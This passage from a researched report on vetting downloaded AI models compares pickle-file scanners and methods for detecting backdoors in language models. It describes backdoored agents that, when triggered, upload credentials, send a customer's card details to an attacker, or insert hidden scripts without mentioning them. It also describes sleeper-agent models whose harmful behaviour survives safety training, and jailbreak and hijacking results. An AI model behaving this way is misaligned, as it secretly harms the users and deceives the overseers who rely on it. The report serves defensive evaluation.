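| The insurer's letters for a whole year | 156,000 | 79% |

If a fault produces an average of one harmful answer per 100,000 prompts, a test would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it. The two-day canary release is hardly more likely to find the fault than the original test, so two days without a harmful answer is little evidence that the model has no rare faults. The case for live monitoring also depends heavily on volume. The insurer receives only 3,000 letters a week, so it would wait 33 weeks on average for the first harmful answer.

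These figures apply to faults that ordinary requests trigger by accident. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a phrase that no customer would ever write and send it at a convenient moment. In that case, a year of normal traffic would not reveal whether the backdoor exists.

A small test can help forecast how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability *p* that each test prompt will produce a harmful answer, even if the model's first answer was harmless. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the ten prompts with the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extend this line to make the forecast.

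Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to estimate the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method suits downloaded models because anyone with the weights can directly calculate the probability of a particular answer. However, it assumes that test prompts resemble real ones, and it would probably miss a well-made backdoor, which can leave the risk near zero for every prompt without the trigger. The ten highest scores would then show no sign of the backdoor.

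Reviewers can also enlarge a test by replaying old requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers did this on a large scale. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Automatic graders then counted several kinds of misbehaviour. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half.

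The researchers' largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour they call calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the gap seems to have come from differences between the replay and the live system, which is a good reason to keep measuring after release. The researchers also set their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000, so even OpenAI's method wasn't designed to find a fault as rare as the one in this example.

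### Meeting a fault is not the same as noticing it

In its first week at full service, the model in the example would give an average of 3.5 harmful answers among 350,000. If staff read a random 1% of answers, they would read 3,500 and have only a 3% chance of seeing a harmful one. An automatic check could scan every answer, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, it would produce about 350 false alarms a week, and at most one alert in a hundred would be real.

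Companies with much greater resources have been slow to notice far more common faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and initially sent 0.8% of requests for one of its Claude models to the wrong type of server, 800 times the rate in the example. Users complained, but their reports at first looked like normal variation, and the company's tests didn't detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, by which time the fault had affected 16% of requests in the worst hour.

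Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar, later case. A bug made the company's programming assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic released it on 26 March 2026 and fixed it on 10 April, and it credits users who sent specific examples with making the fixes possible.

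Both faults were accidents in the software around the model, and they made answers visibly worse for people who cared about quality. A backdoor, however, might produce answers that look normal. If one made the insurer's model file certain complaints as general correspondence, the customers wouldn't know why nobody had replied. The staff who read every letter in that category would notice, but under the insurer's plan they stop after three months. It would be better for them to keep reading a random sample after that, chosen so that nobody outside the team can predict it.

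### Privacy and small teams

Investigators need to see the requests that went wrong, but storing requests puts the people who wrote them at risk. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can look at conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported, and the company says this made the 2025 faults harder to investigate. The insurer's logs contain medical and bank details and expire after 30 days. Anthropic's first fault lasted 30 days before the company deployed a fix, so if the insurer had a similar fault, it could start losing the earliest evidence just as it found the cause.

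As a compromise, the insurer could delete the text of letters after 30 days but keep the time, the model's digest and the chosen category for longer. These records would show when the pattern of decisions changed, but not which words caused the change. They aren't fully anonymous, as Rao and colleagues cite research on how timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user. The insurer could also let staff who report a mistake preserve the letter involved, with a recorded reason and limited access.

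Small teams may not have anyone available to read an alert in time to act on it. Experts at NIST's workshops described high monitoring costs, a shortage of qualified staff and logs scattered across several systems. They also said it was often unclear how an organisation would respond to something unusual. These are practitioners' reports rather than measurements, but the workshops drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

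A small team should rely more on containment than on monitoring. A firewall rule, or a program that rejects any answer outside the permitted categories, works overnight without anyone watching. The team can reserve urgent alerts for events that should never happen, such as an attempted connection from a server that has no reason to make one, and have the system take that server out of service automatically. Automatic shutdown needs a fallback, or an attacker could use it to stop the service. Most other signals can wait for a weekly review.

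### Official requirements to monitor deployed models

US federal agencies have a binding duty to monitor some of their AI systems, but the White House Office of Management and Budget's recent memorandum on language models doesn't require them to monitor deployed models for faults. The memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), mainly concerns contracts, in which agencies must require suppliers to provide truthful and politically neutral models. Agencies also had until March 2026 to give their staff a way to report answers that break these principles, which can help to reveal faults.

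It also exempts models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, including many downloaded ones. A footnote says agencies should still set up procedures to check such models against both the new principles and an earlier memorandum, M-25-21, before using them. Rao and colleagues cite M-25-21 as the source of the federal requirements for continuous monitoring.

Those requirements cover high-impact uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems and have people review them periodically, where feasible, to find harm to their performance or security. The monitoring must be designed to detect changes after deployment, and an agency must stop any use that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. The duty depends on the use, so it still applies when the model is a free download.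 Using a downloaded model to sort benefit claims could well be covered, but using it to suggest newsletter titles almost certainly wouldn't be.

None of this binds a private insurer. The eight cyber agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, but their guidance is advisory. Rao and colleagues describe the difficulties of monitoring but set no rules, and they found that practitioners lack trusted standards even for what to measure. A company that wants a firm requirement has to write its own. The most useful version would specify who reads the alerts, how quickly they must respond, and which findings trigger a rollback without further discussion.

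## How reliably file scanners tell harmful models from harmless ones

Review panels, pipelines and format rules all use file scanners to some extent, so the scanners' error rates matter. A scanner's false negative rate is the share of malicious models it passes, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless models it flags. Most of the evidence concerns pickle files.

### Reading a pickle without running it

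Python keeps intermediate results on a stack as it executes a pickle's instructions. One instruction might import a function and put it on the stack, and a later one might call that function with arguments from the stack. A static scanner can record both steps without running the function, because it only reads the instructions. Python's pickletools module prints the instructions in readable form, and Hugging Face displays the imports of each pickle on its site.

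Deciding which imports are dangerous is harder. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, a list of forbidden functions. Harmless models seldom need these functions, so ModelScan raises fairly few false alarms. However, Kellas and colleagues showed that it misses harmful functions that aren't on the list.

Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, flags everything that isn't on an allowlist. So, like a restricted loader, it catches new kinds of attack but also flags harmless models that need unlisted functions. PickleScan, the scanner behind Hugging Face's labels, combines an allowlist with a blocklist.

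Both kinds of list judge a function by its name. This causes trouble with common functions such as Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. Many image-recognition models use it to fetch their own `forward` method, the code that processes an input, but an attacker can use it to fetch something dangerous. Forbidding `getattr` therefore flags many harmless models, while permitting it lets some harmful ones through. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) points out that longer lists don't solve this, because the same function can be harmless or malicious depending on its arguments and effects.

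A scanner can instead track how the file would use each function. DITTO, the tool that Qin and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. It starts the framework's own loader, so that it finds the pickle data where a real load would, and intercepts the data before Python runs it.
2. It works through the instructions on a simulated stack. It carries out routine steps, but puts a labelled placeholder wherever the file would import, call or alter something not known to be safe.
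3. It traces each sensitive operation back to the steps it depends on and discards the rest.
4. It gives what remains to a language model, which judges whether the operations belong to ordinary loading.

In one malicious file, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept only the two in which the file imported `eval`, which runs text as Python code, and called it on the attacker's code. Discarding routine steps shortens the language model's input by 89% on average. It also reduces false alarms, which rose from 7 to 50 when the researchers skipped this filtering.

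Fickling also simulates part of the loading process and gives reasons for its verdicts. In an example from Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024), it labels a file "likely overtly malicious", mainly because of an unsafe import and partly because of an unused variable. Qin and colleagues still class Fickling with the scanners that judge by name, because it ignores changes during loading when it assesses risk.

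### Four scanners on the same files

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and the three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. About a third of these models came from Kellas and colleagues, and the rest came from Qin and colleagues' own study of where scanners fail. They ran every tool on the same laptop.

| Scanner | Models scanned, of 1,051 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Average time per model |
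|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO, average of three runs | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 seconds |

The error rates cover only the models that each tool managed to scan, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they are. All three tools failed to scan the same seven malicious models, so PickleScan caught at most 85 of the 92 despite its 0% false-negative rate. ModelScan passed seven malicious models, and its 8.4% rate implies that it scanned about 83 and failed to scan the other nine. A pipeline that released every model ModelScan didn't flag would have let through about 16 of the 92.

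PickleScan's weakness is false alarms. In an earlier part of the study, it flagged 177 (25.1%) of 706 models that the researchers inspected by hand and found harmless. Hugging Face had labeled 21 of them "unsafe" and had no valid scan result for the other 685. Without the 21 labeled unsafe, the false alarm rate would still be 22.8%. It is unclear how well the 685 represent ordinary downloads, since files without a valid result from one scanner may be unusual in other ways.

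DITTO's results are excellent, but the same team built both the tool and the benchmark. The team made nine of the 92 malicious files itself to demonstrate weaknesses in older scanners that DITTO is designed to address. The sample is also small, so even with no misses in 92 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%.

DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. The main results come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. An organisation that adopts this kind of scanner should therefore keep the language model's version fixed and repeat the test if it has to change.

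Over the three runs with DeepSeek, DITTO raised 20 false alarms. In seven of them, the language model's reasoning described ordinary loading, but its verdict was "likely malicious". The other 13 arose because the language model had too little information to be sure. A reviewer could probably dismiss the first seven quickly, because DITTO shows the recorded operations next to the verdict. An attacker might put text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this, though the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

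### Why the same scanner scores so differently

Ali and Case also tested the older scanners on Kellas and colleagues' collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, and report that PickleScan flagged 16 (6.3%) of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues' benchmark includes the same collection, with one file relabelled as harmless. Their totals imply that PickleScan flagged roughly 95 of these models.

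The two teams probably counted different scanner results as flags. Hugging Face's labels show how much this can matter. Among 8,859 recent pickle files with a valid result, Qin and colleagues counted 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A pipeline that held only "unsafe" files would hold 0.2% of the total, and one that also held "caution" files would hold 34%. An organisation should decide which labels count as a flag before it compares products, because that decision may affect its workload more than the choice of scanner.

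The results for Fickling differ even more. Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it caught every malicious file in the company's own test and passed 99% of the safe ones. Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5% of safe files. Trail of Bits had built a list of permitted functions from 3,000 pickle files, whereas Qin and colleagues describe a default list that permits only a few basic Python functions. Ali and Case found that Fickling flagged all 252 harmless models but detected only 2 of the 84 malicious ones, because it couldn't read a common PyTorch archive format and crashed on some instructions. An organisation that wants to use Fickling would have to configure the list for its own libraries and then test it on models it already knows.

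ModelScan gives steadier results on test collections. Kellas et al. and later Ali and Case both found that it flagged 16 of the 252 harmless models and missed 9 of the 84 malicious ones, a miss rate of 10.7%. It did much worse on 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face in 2026, detecting only 29%, while PickleScan detected 56%. Attackers have got malicious files past existing scanners, so a miss rate measured on older samples may be too low.

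Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs models in isolation and reports only those that do something harmful. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Twenty-three of those 37 ran without doing harm, and 16 of the 23 only printed text. Most of GPT-4.1-nano's misses in the DITTO study also seem to have been harmless demonstrations. When deciding whether to admit a model, it is reasonable to count such files as malicious, because a weights file that runs a stranger's command should not be in production, even if the command is harmless.

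### A scanner as a certification gate

Nice (2026) asked whether static analysis is dependable enough to serve as a "certification gate" between public hubs and a company's internal registry. For the study, *Detecting AI Pickling*, written for the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, Nice used pickletools, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan to inspect clean model files and versions with injected code. The files covered three common ways of saving a model and several kinds of high-risk instruction.

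These methods could detect injected code before anyone loaded a file, so scanning is useful. But some tools flagged too many harmless models, and others missed injected code in certain formats. Nice concludes that a pass-or-fail rule based on one tool is brittle. A company might choose a scanner that performed well on PyTorch files, then trust a passing result for a format the scanner handles badly. New evasion methods can also weaken a rule that worked when the company adopted it.

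A company could run two scanners and investigate only the files that both flag, but this would remove fewer false alarms than it might expect because the scanners' mistakes overlap. ModelScan and PickleScan had the same 16 false positives in Ali and Case's test, and all three older scanners flagged all 21 of the harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", so requiring agreement would have removed none of these false alarms. Most of the 21 were image-recognition models that use `getattr` normally.

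Holding a file when either scanner flags it will catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. To tell real alarms from false ones, a company needs a different method, such as tracking how the file uses the flagged function, or a person who checks this by hand.

### One malicious model among 1,000

Suppose an organisation scans 1,000 pickle models, one of which is malicious. With PickleScan's false positive rate of 25.1%, about 251 of the 999 harmless models will trigger an alarm. Even if the scanner catches the malicious one, only 1 alarm in 252 is real. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, there are about 7 false alarms, and 1 alarm in 8 is real.

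| Scanner | False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | 99.5% | 994 | 0.1% |
| PickleScan | 25.1% | 251 | 0.4% |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 49 | 2% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 7 | 12.5% |

The table is based on the assumption that each scanner reads every file and catches the malicious one. At 15 minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 63 hours on PickleScan's false alarms and less than two on DITTO's. DITTO takes about 4 seconds longer per model, or a little over an hour of computer time for all 1,000, which is worthwhile because it saves the reviewer more than 60 hours.

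ModelScan's row looks better than it should because the tool fails to scan many files. At the coverage Qin and colleagues measured, it would fail to scan about 207 of the 1,000 models and wrongly flag about 39 of the others. The organisation should hold unscanned files, so it would have nearly 250 models to deal with in total, about as many as with PickleScan. Ordinary downloads would probably produce fewer scan failures, because many of the benchmark's files had no valid Hugging Face result.

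For any scanner, if *p* is the share of models that are malicious, the share of alarms that are real is:

*p* × (1 − false negative rate) ÷ [*p* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate]

When malicious models are rare, their share of all models, *p*, matters as much as the scanner's quality. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for *p* may well be too high. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 7,700. At that rate, even a scanner with DITTO's accuracy would raise about 54 false alarms for each malicious model it correctly flagged. Models from established publishers are probably malicious even less often, though a company whose engineers download from unknown accounts may face a higher rate.

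Ali and Case got similar results on real uploads. They ran several static scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of the models, and manual inspection confirmed 8 of those (1.4%) as malicious.

Scanning is still useful despite these figures. Without a scanner, the organisation would have to examine all 1,000 models to find the malicious one, whereas PickleScan narrows the search to about 252. But a reviewer who has dismissed 200 alarms in a row may dismiss the next one without looking.

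### Suspicious files and confirmed malware

Companies that sell scanners often publish large counts of risky models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The company treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This policy is defensible for a scanner, but it means the count mostly measures how many models contain risky features rather than how many are malicious.

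In an older count, published in *Taking Security at Face Value*, Protect AI found 1,347 models with functions that can execute arbitrary code that Hugging Face's scans hadn't marked as unsafe. Some of these models may have been attacks, but this count doesn't show how many either.

| Count | What it includes | Number | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, older count | Models with functions that can run arbitrary code | 3,354 | Over 400,000 models |
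| Protect AI, April 2025 | Models with an "unsafe/suspicious" issue | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Models identified as malicious after analysis of their code | 91 | Over 705,000 models |

Zhao and colleagues' tool extracted the suspicious code and traced what it would do. The threats they found included remote control of the victim's machine and theft of browser passwords. Their count and Protect AI's later one aren't directly comparable, because the searches covered different periods and used different methods. But Protect AI's count is more than 500 times as large, and having twice as many models to search can't explain much of that difference.

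The software company JFrog (2025) examined every model that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. It also counted over 28,000 models labeled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and warned that users learn to ignore such labels. JFrog was launching a competing scanner at the time, so it had a reason to stress the faults of existing ones. However, academic researchers Qin and colleagues found that all 21 "unsafe" files in their sample were harmless, which is consistent with JFrog's figure. Hugging Face acknowledges in *Third-party scanner* that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

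Even a confirmed case may not be an attack. Security researchers upload test files to see whether scanners detect them, and Ali and Case classified only two of their 41 malicious models as real-world malware. When a supplier quotes a count of malicious files, a buyer should ask how many of them someone examined and how many would have harmed a user.

### Acting on a pass, a flag or a failed scan

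A model that passes the scan should go on to the next check, usually a test load on a disposable machine. How much a pass lowers the risk depends on the scanner's miss rate. If 1 model in 1,000 is malicious and ModelScan misses 8.4% of them, a model that passes has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being malicious. If ModelScan misses 71%, as it did among Ali and Case's 41 models, the chance is about 1 in 1,300. A reviewer can't know which miss rate applies to the next attack, so a pass isn't strong enough evidence to skip the test load.

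The pipeline should hold a flagged model until somebody finds out what the flagged function would do. Under the pipeline rule described earlier, a "malicious" result ends the request, while a warning leads to quarantine. Flags from a scanner that judges functions by name are too unreliable to end a request, so they should count as warnings. The pipeline should reserve "malicious" for cases in which a reviewer, or a tool that tracks usage, has identified a harmful operation.

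If the same publisher offers the weights in safetensors format, the easiest way to resolve a flag is often to use those instead of investigating the pickle. Otherwise, a reviewer checks the flagged function's arguments and what the file does with the result. For example, the scanner might flag `getattr` in an older image-recognition model that the insurer wants to use to assess photographs of damaged cars. If the file only fetches the model's own `forward` method, the reviewer can record a false alarm and let the model continue to the test load. If the file would run a system command or contact an outside address, the reviewer blocks it, reports it to the hub and checks whether anyone in the company has already opened it.

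The recorded exception should apply only to that file's digest and that use of the function. Adding `getattr` to the allowlist for every model would save time, but the scanner would no longer flag files that misuse it. If the reviewer can't work out what a flagged operation does, the team should keep the model in quarantine or choose another.

**A file that the scanner can't read** should also stay in quarantine, but a failed scan is weak evidence that the file is malicious. Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in the 685 pickle models that lacked a valid Hugging Face result, but none of the older scanners could read seven of their malicious files. The review team can try a second scanner that supports the format or look for a safetensors copy. If neither works, a programmer can open the file with a restricted loader on a disposable machine and convert the weights. If that also fails,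 the model should not reach production without a waiver.

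## Whether tests before deployment can find hidden harmful behaviour

A file scanner looks for instructions that a computer would execute. A backdoor in the weights is only a slight difference in some of the numbers and contains no such instructions, so a clean scan is no evidence that a model behaves well.

Ordinary test scores can miss a backdoor because a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, averages a model's performance over prompts that don't contain the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with about 9,000 invented conversations in which an assistant issues commands to carry out programming tasks. They put two copies of each conversation into the training data, one that gave a date before 2026 and one that gave a date in 2026 and added a command to upload the user's credentials. The assistant's reply was the same in both copies.

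The resulting models made the upload on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned it. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, stayed within about half a point of the original's average over 18 benchmarks. The smaller one lost about six points, but a reviewer would probably have blamed ordinary fine-tuning, since models trained only on the harmless copies scored about the same as the poisoned ones. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) similarly reports a loss of less than 1% on a test of conversation for models that leaked data when certain words appeared together.

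TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is a partial exception. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and compared them with clean versions. Average scores stayed within about 2.5%, but TruthfulQA results moved by up to 10%. Pallakonda's larger model moved by less than 0.3 points on that test, so an unusual TruthfulQA score is worth investigating, but a normal score does not rule out a backdoor.

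### From sleeper agents to 250 documents

Much of this research follows *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave helpfully in one context and harmfully in another, depending, for instance, on the year stated in the prompt. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour could survive the usual safety training, including training on human ratings and on prompts designed to provoke bad answers. In some cases, training on such prompts taught the models to recognise the triggers for the harmful behaviour more precisely. The models then looked safer in tests but could still behave harmfully when triggered.

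Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an outsider would have to contribute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some normal text, a trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

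An honest laboratory could collect 250 poisoned documents from the web without noticing. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and other backdoors can require more examples. In 161 fine-tuning runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, no model learned a backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

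### Searching a model for its trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template, which can make a poisoned model repeat fragments of the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases and tests their effect. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answers much less varied. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too.

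The scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, so it suits an intake review. It works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 such backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

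Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search, which a reviewer can use when they know which behaviour to look for. They added about 24,000 random words and word fragments, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and ranked the additions by how often the behaviour appeared. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The true trigger often ranked first, but the researchers had put it on the list, and a real attacker's trigger could be a phrase that isn't on any list. Three automatic methods that had to construct the trigger never found it. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards without any backdoor.

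Some triggers are easier to find because related phrases also set them off. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that suggests roughly what a trigger is. For a model whose trigger was a marked-up form of the word "deployment", the method proposed strings such as "deploy". None of them set off the backdoor, but a reviewer would have known to try similar strings next.

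Reviewers can also search for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each word fragment. It then compares the result with a few harmless fine-tunes to remove the changes that any fine-tuning would cause. The fragment that stands out most is the suspected trigger. This worked in all 14 ordinary cases on two small models, but Khilar then defeated the method by training a model to keep the measured signal low while its backdoor worked as well as before.

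Pallakonda and colleagues tested two other approaches. In the first, they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, and checked whether the model took the harmful action without its trigger. In the second, they measured how far the model's weights had moved from the base model's and compared this with the change in a harmless model trained the same way.

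| Method | What the reviewer needs | Tested on | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Found 36 of 41 fixed-answer backdoors; flagged 0 of 13 clean models | Varied answers, such as insecure code |
| Word search (Hughes and colleagues) | A way to run the model, and the behaviour to look for | Six models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | The trigger has to be on the list |
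| Weight reading (Khilar) | Weights, base model, about five clean fine-tunes | Mainly two models under 0.5 billion parameters | Found 14 of 14; flagged 0 of 6 clean models | An attacker who knows the method |
| High temperature (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights, and a way to recognise the harmful action | Two sizes of one model family, one date trigger | Harmful action in 2–4% of untriggered answers; never in the clean model | Other harmful actions untested |
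| Weight movement (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Base model and the exact training method | The same models | Weights moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as in the clean model | Publishers may misstate the training method |

Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes that separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. But a probe can react to a trigger only if the trigger is in the input, so probes are better suited to monitoring a live model than to clearing it before deployment.

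The broadest assessment comes from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency that ran a programme on backdoors for several years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that analysing a model's weights is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Searching for triggers worked better but required far more computation. They consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, and found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model.

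There may also be a theoretical limit on what tests can find. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Khilar also cites an opposing argument that if a model could learn a trigger from poisoned training data, an inspector should be able to recover it. The proofs don't cover today's large language models, but they are a good reason to distrust any claim that a product can find every backdoor.

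### Why a template is easier to check than weights

A malicious chat template can produce the same symptoms as a backdoor in the weights, but a reviewer can read the template. In the experiments by Fogel and colleagues, the malicious part was fewer than ten lines long. The trigger could be an ordinary request such as "please answer precisely", and the attack worked about equally well in four programs for running models.

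The consequences are worse when the model can take actions. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a template that reacted to the words on a payment form. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. A programming agent added a hidden script to a web application when the developer asked it to make the application "production ready", and didn't mention the script in its explanation.

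Testing the model's answers would not have revealed either template unless the tests included the trigger, because without it the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the original template. Reading the templates would have revealed both. A suspicious template goes through the messages, checks whether the user's text contains a particular phrase, and then inserts extra instructions. Each step can be legitimate, but the combination is unusual in a script meant to format text. An attacker can disguise these steps, for example by encoding the phrase, but unexplained encoded text is itself a good reason to reject a template.

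Reading the templates is also manageable. In April 2026, all the GGUF repositories on Hugging Face together contained only 3,130 distinct templates. An organisation could therefore have a programmer read each template once, record its digest, and accept identical copies automatically, but it could not review weights in a comparable way.

### What government evaluations have found

Ordinary evaluation finds many problems that nobody has tried to hide. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published several assessments of open-weight models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) includes tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions into an email or document that the model reads. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents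 using leading US models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so readers may suspect a political motive. But CAISI didn't find the same weakness in every Chinese model. Its later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked. A reviewer should therefore test the particular model instead of inferring its behaviour from the publisher's country.

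GLM-5.2 also shows how much a result can depend on the form of the test. It refused most requests that openly described a malicious cyberattack, but never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work.

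How much these findings matter depends on how the model is used. The insurer's model can only choose a category, so its willingness to write attack software is almost irrelevant. Its resistance to hijacking matters more because strangers write the letters it reads. Both matter for a company that gives its programmers a coding agent.

CAISI's assessments are useful for shortlisting models, but they don't certify that a model is safe. The GLM-5.2 report covers capability, hijacking and safeguards, and describes no search for backdoors. CAISI also tested one particular version on its own servers, while an organisation may download a copy that a volunteer has compressed.

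### A test set for an intake review

A proportionate test set covers what the model will do, what people might make it do, and how it differs from the model it came from. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Part | What reviewers do | What should hold up approval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tasks | Run several hundred real examples with known answers, and repeat one or two of the publisher's benchmarks | Costly mistakes, or scores well below the published ones |
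| Misuse | Try 50–100 harmful requests that users of this service might make, and documents with planted instructions | Harmful answers that other safeguards wouldn't stop |
| Code | Set about 100 programming tasks and check the results for known security flaws | More flaws than the base model produces, or flaws tied to one date or project |
| Tool use | Connect imitation tools and record every call | Any call that the task didn't need |
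| Comparison | Give the same prompts to the original base model | Differences that cluster around a name, topic or date |

Repeating a published benchmark mainly catches mistakes in the reviewers' own set-up. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 before relying on the other test results. Cutting off the test machine's internet access also keeps models from looking up the answers. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a security challenge by finding the solution online. Reviewers should read a sample of the full test records as well as the scores.

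Reviewers can test tool use without building everything themselves by using AgentDojo, an open-source framework that CAISI has used. It simulates a workplace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Reviewers should judge the model by the recorded calls, since Pallakonda's models never mentioned the malicious one. Running some tasks at a high temperature also takes little effort. In Pallakonda's study, 1,000 ordinary tasks at the highest temperature setting would have produced roughly 20 to 40 unauthorised uploads. Unlike the researchers, reviewers won't know exactly which command to look for, but an upload to an unknown address should stand out in a test with only a few imitation tools.

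The comparison works best for a fine-tuned or compressed copy, where the original is available. Small differences are normal, so reviewers should look for patterns. If the download is the base model, as in the insurer's case, there may be no trusted original. Reviewers can then compare it with another model of similar ability, though many of the differences will be harmless.

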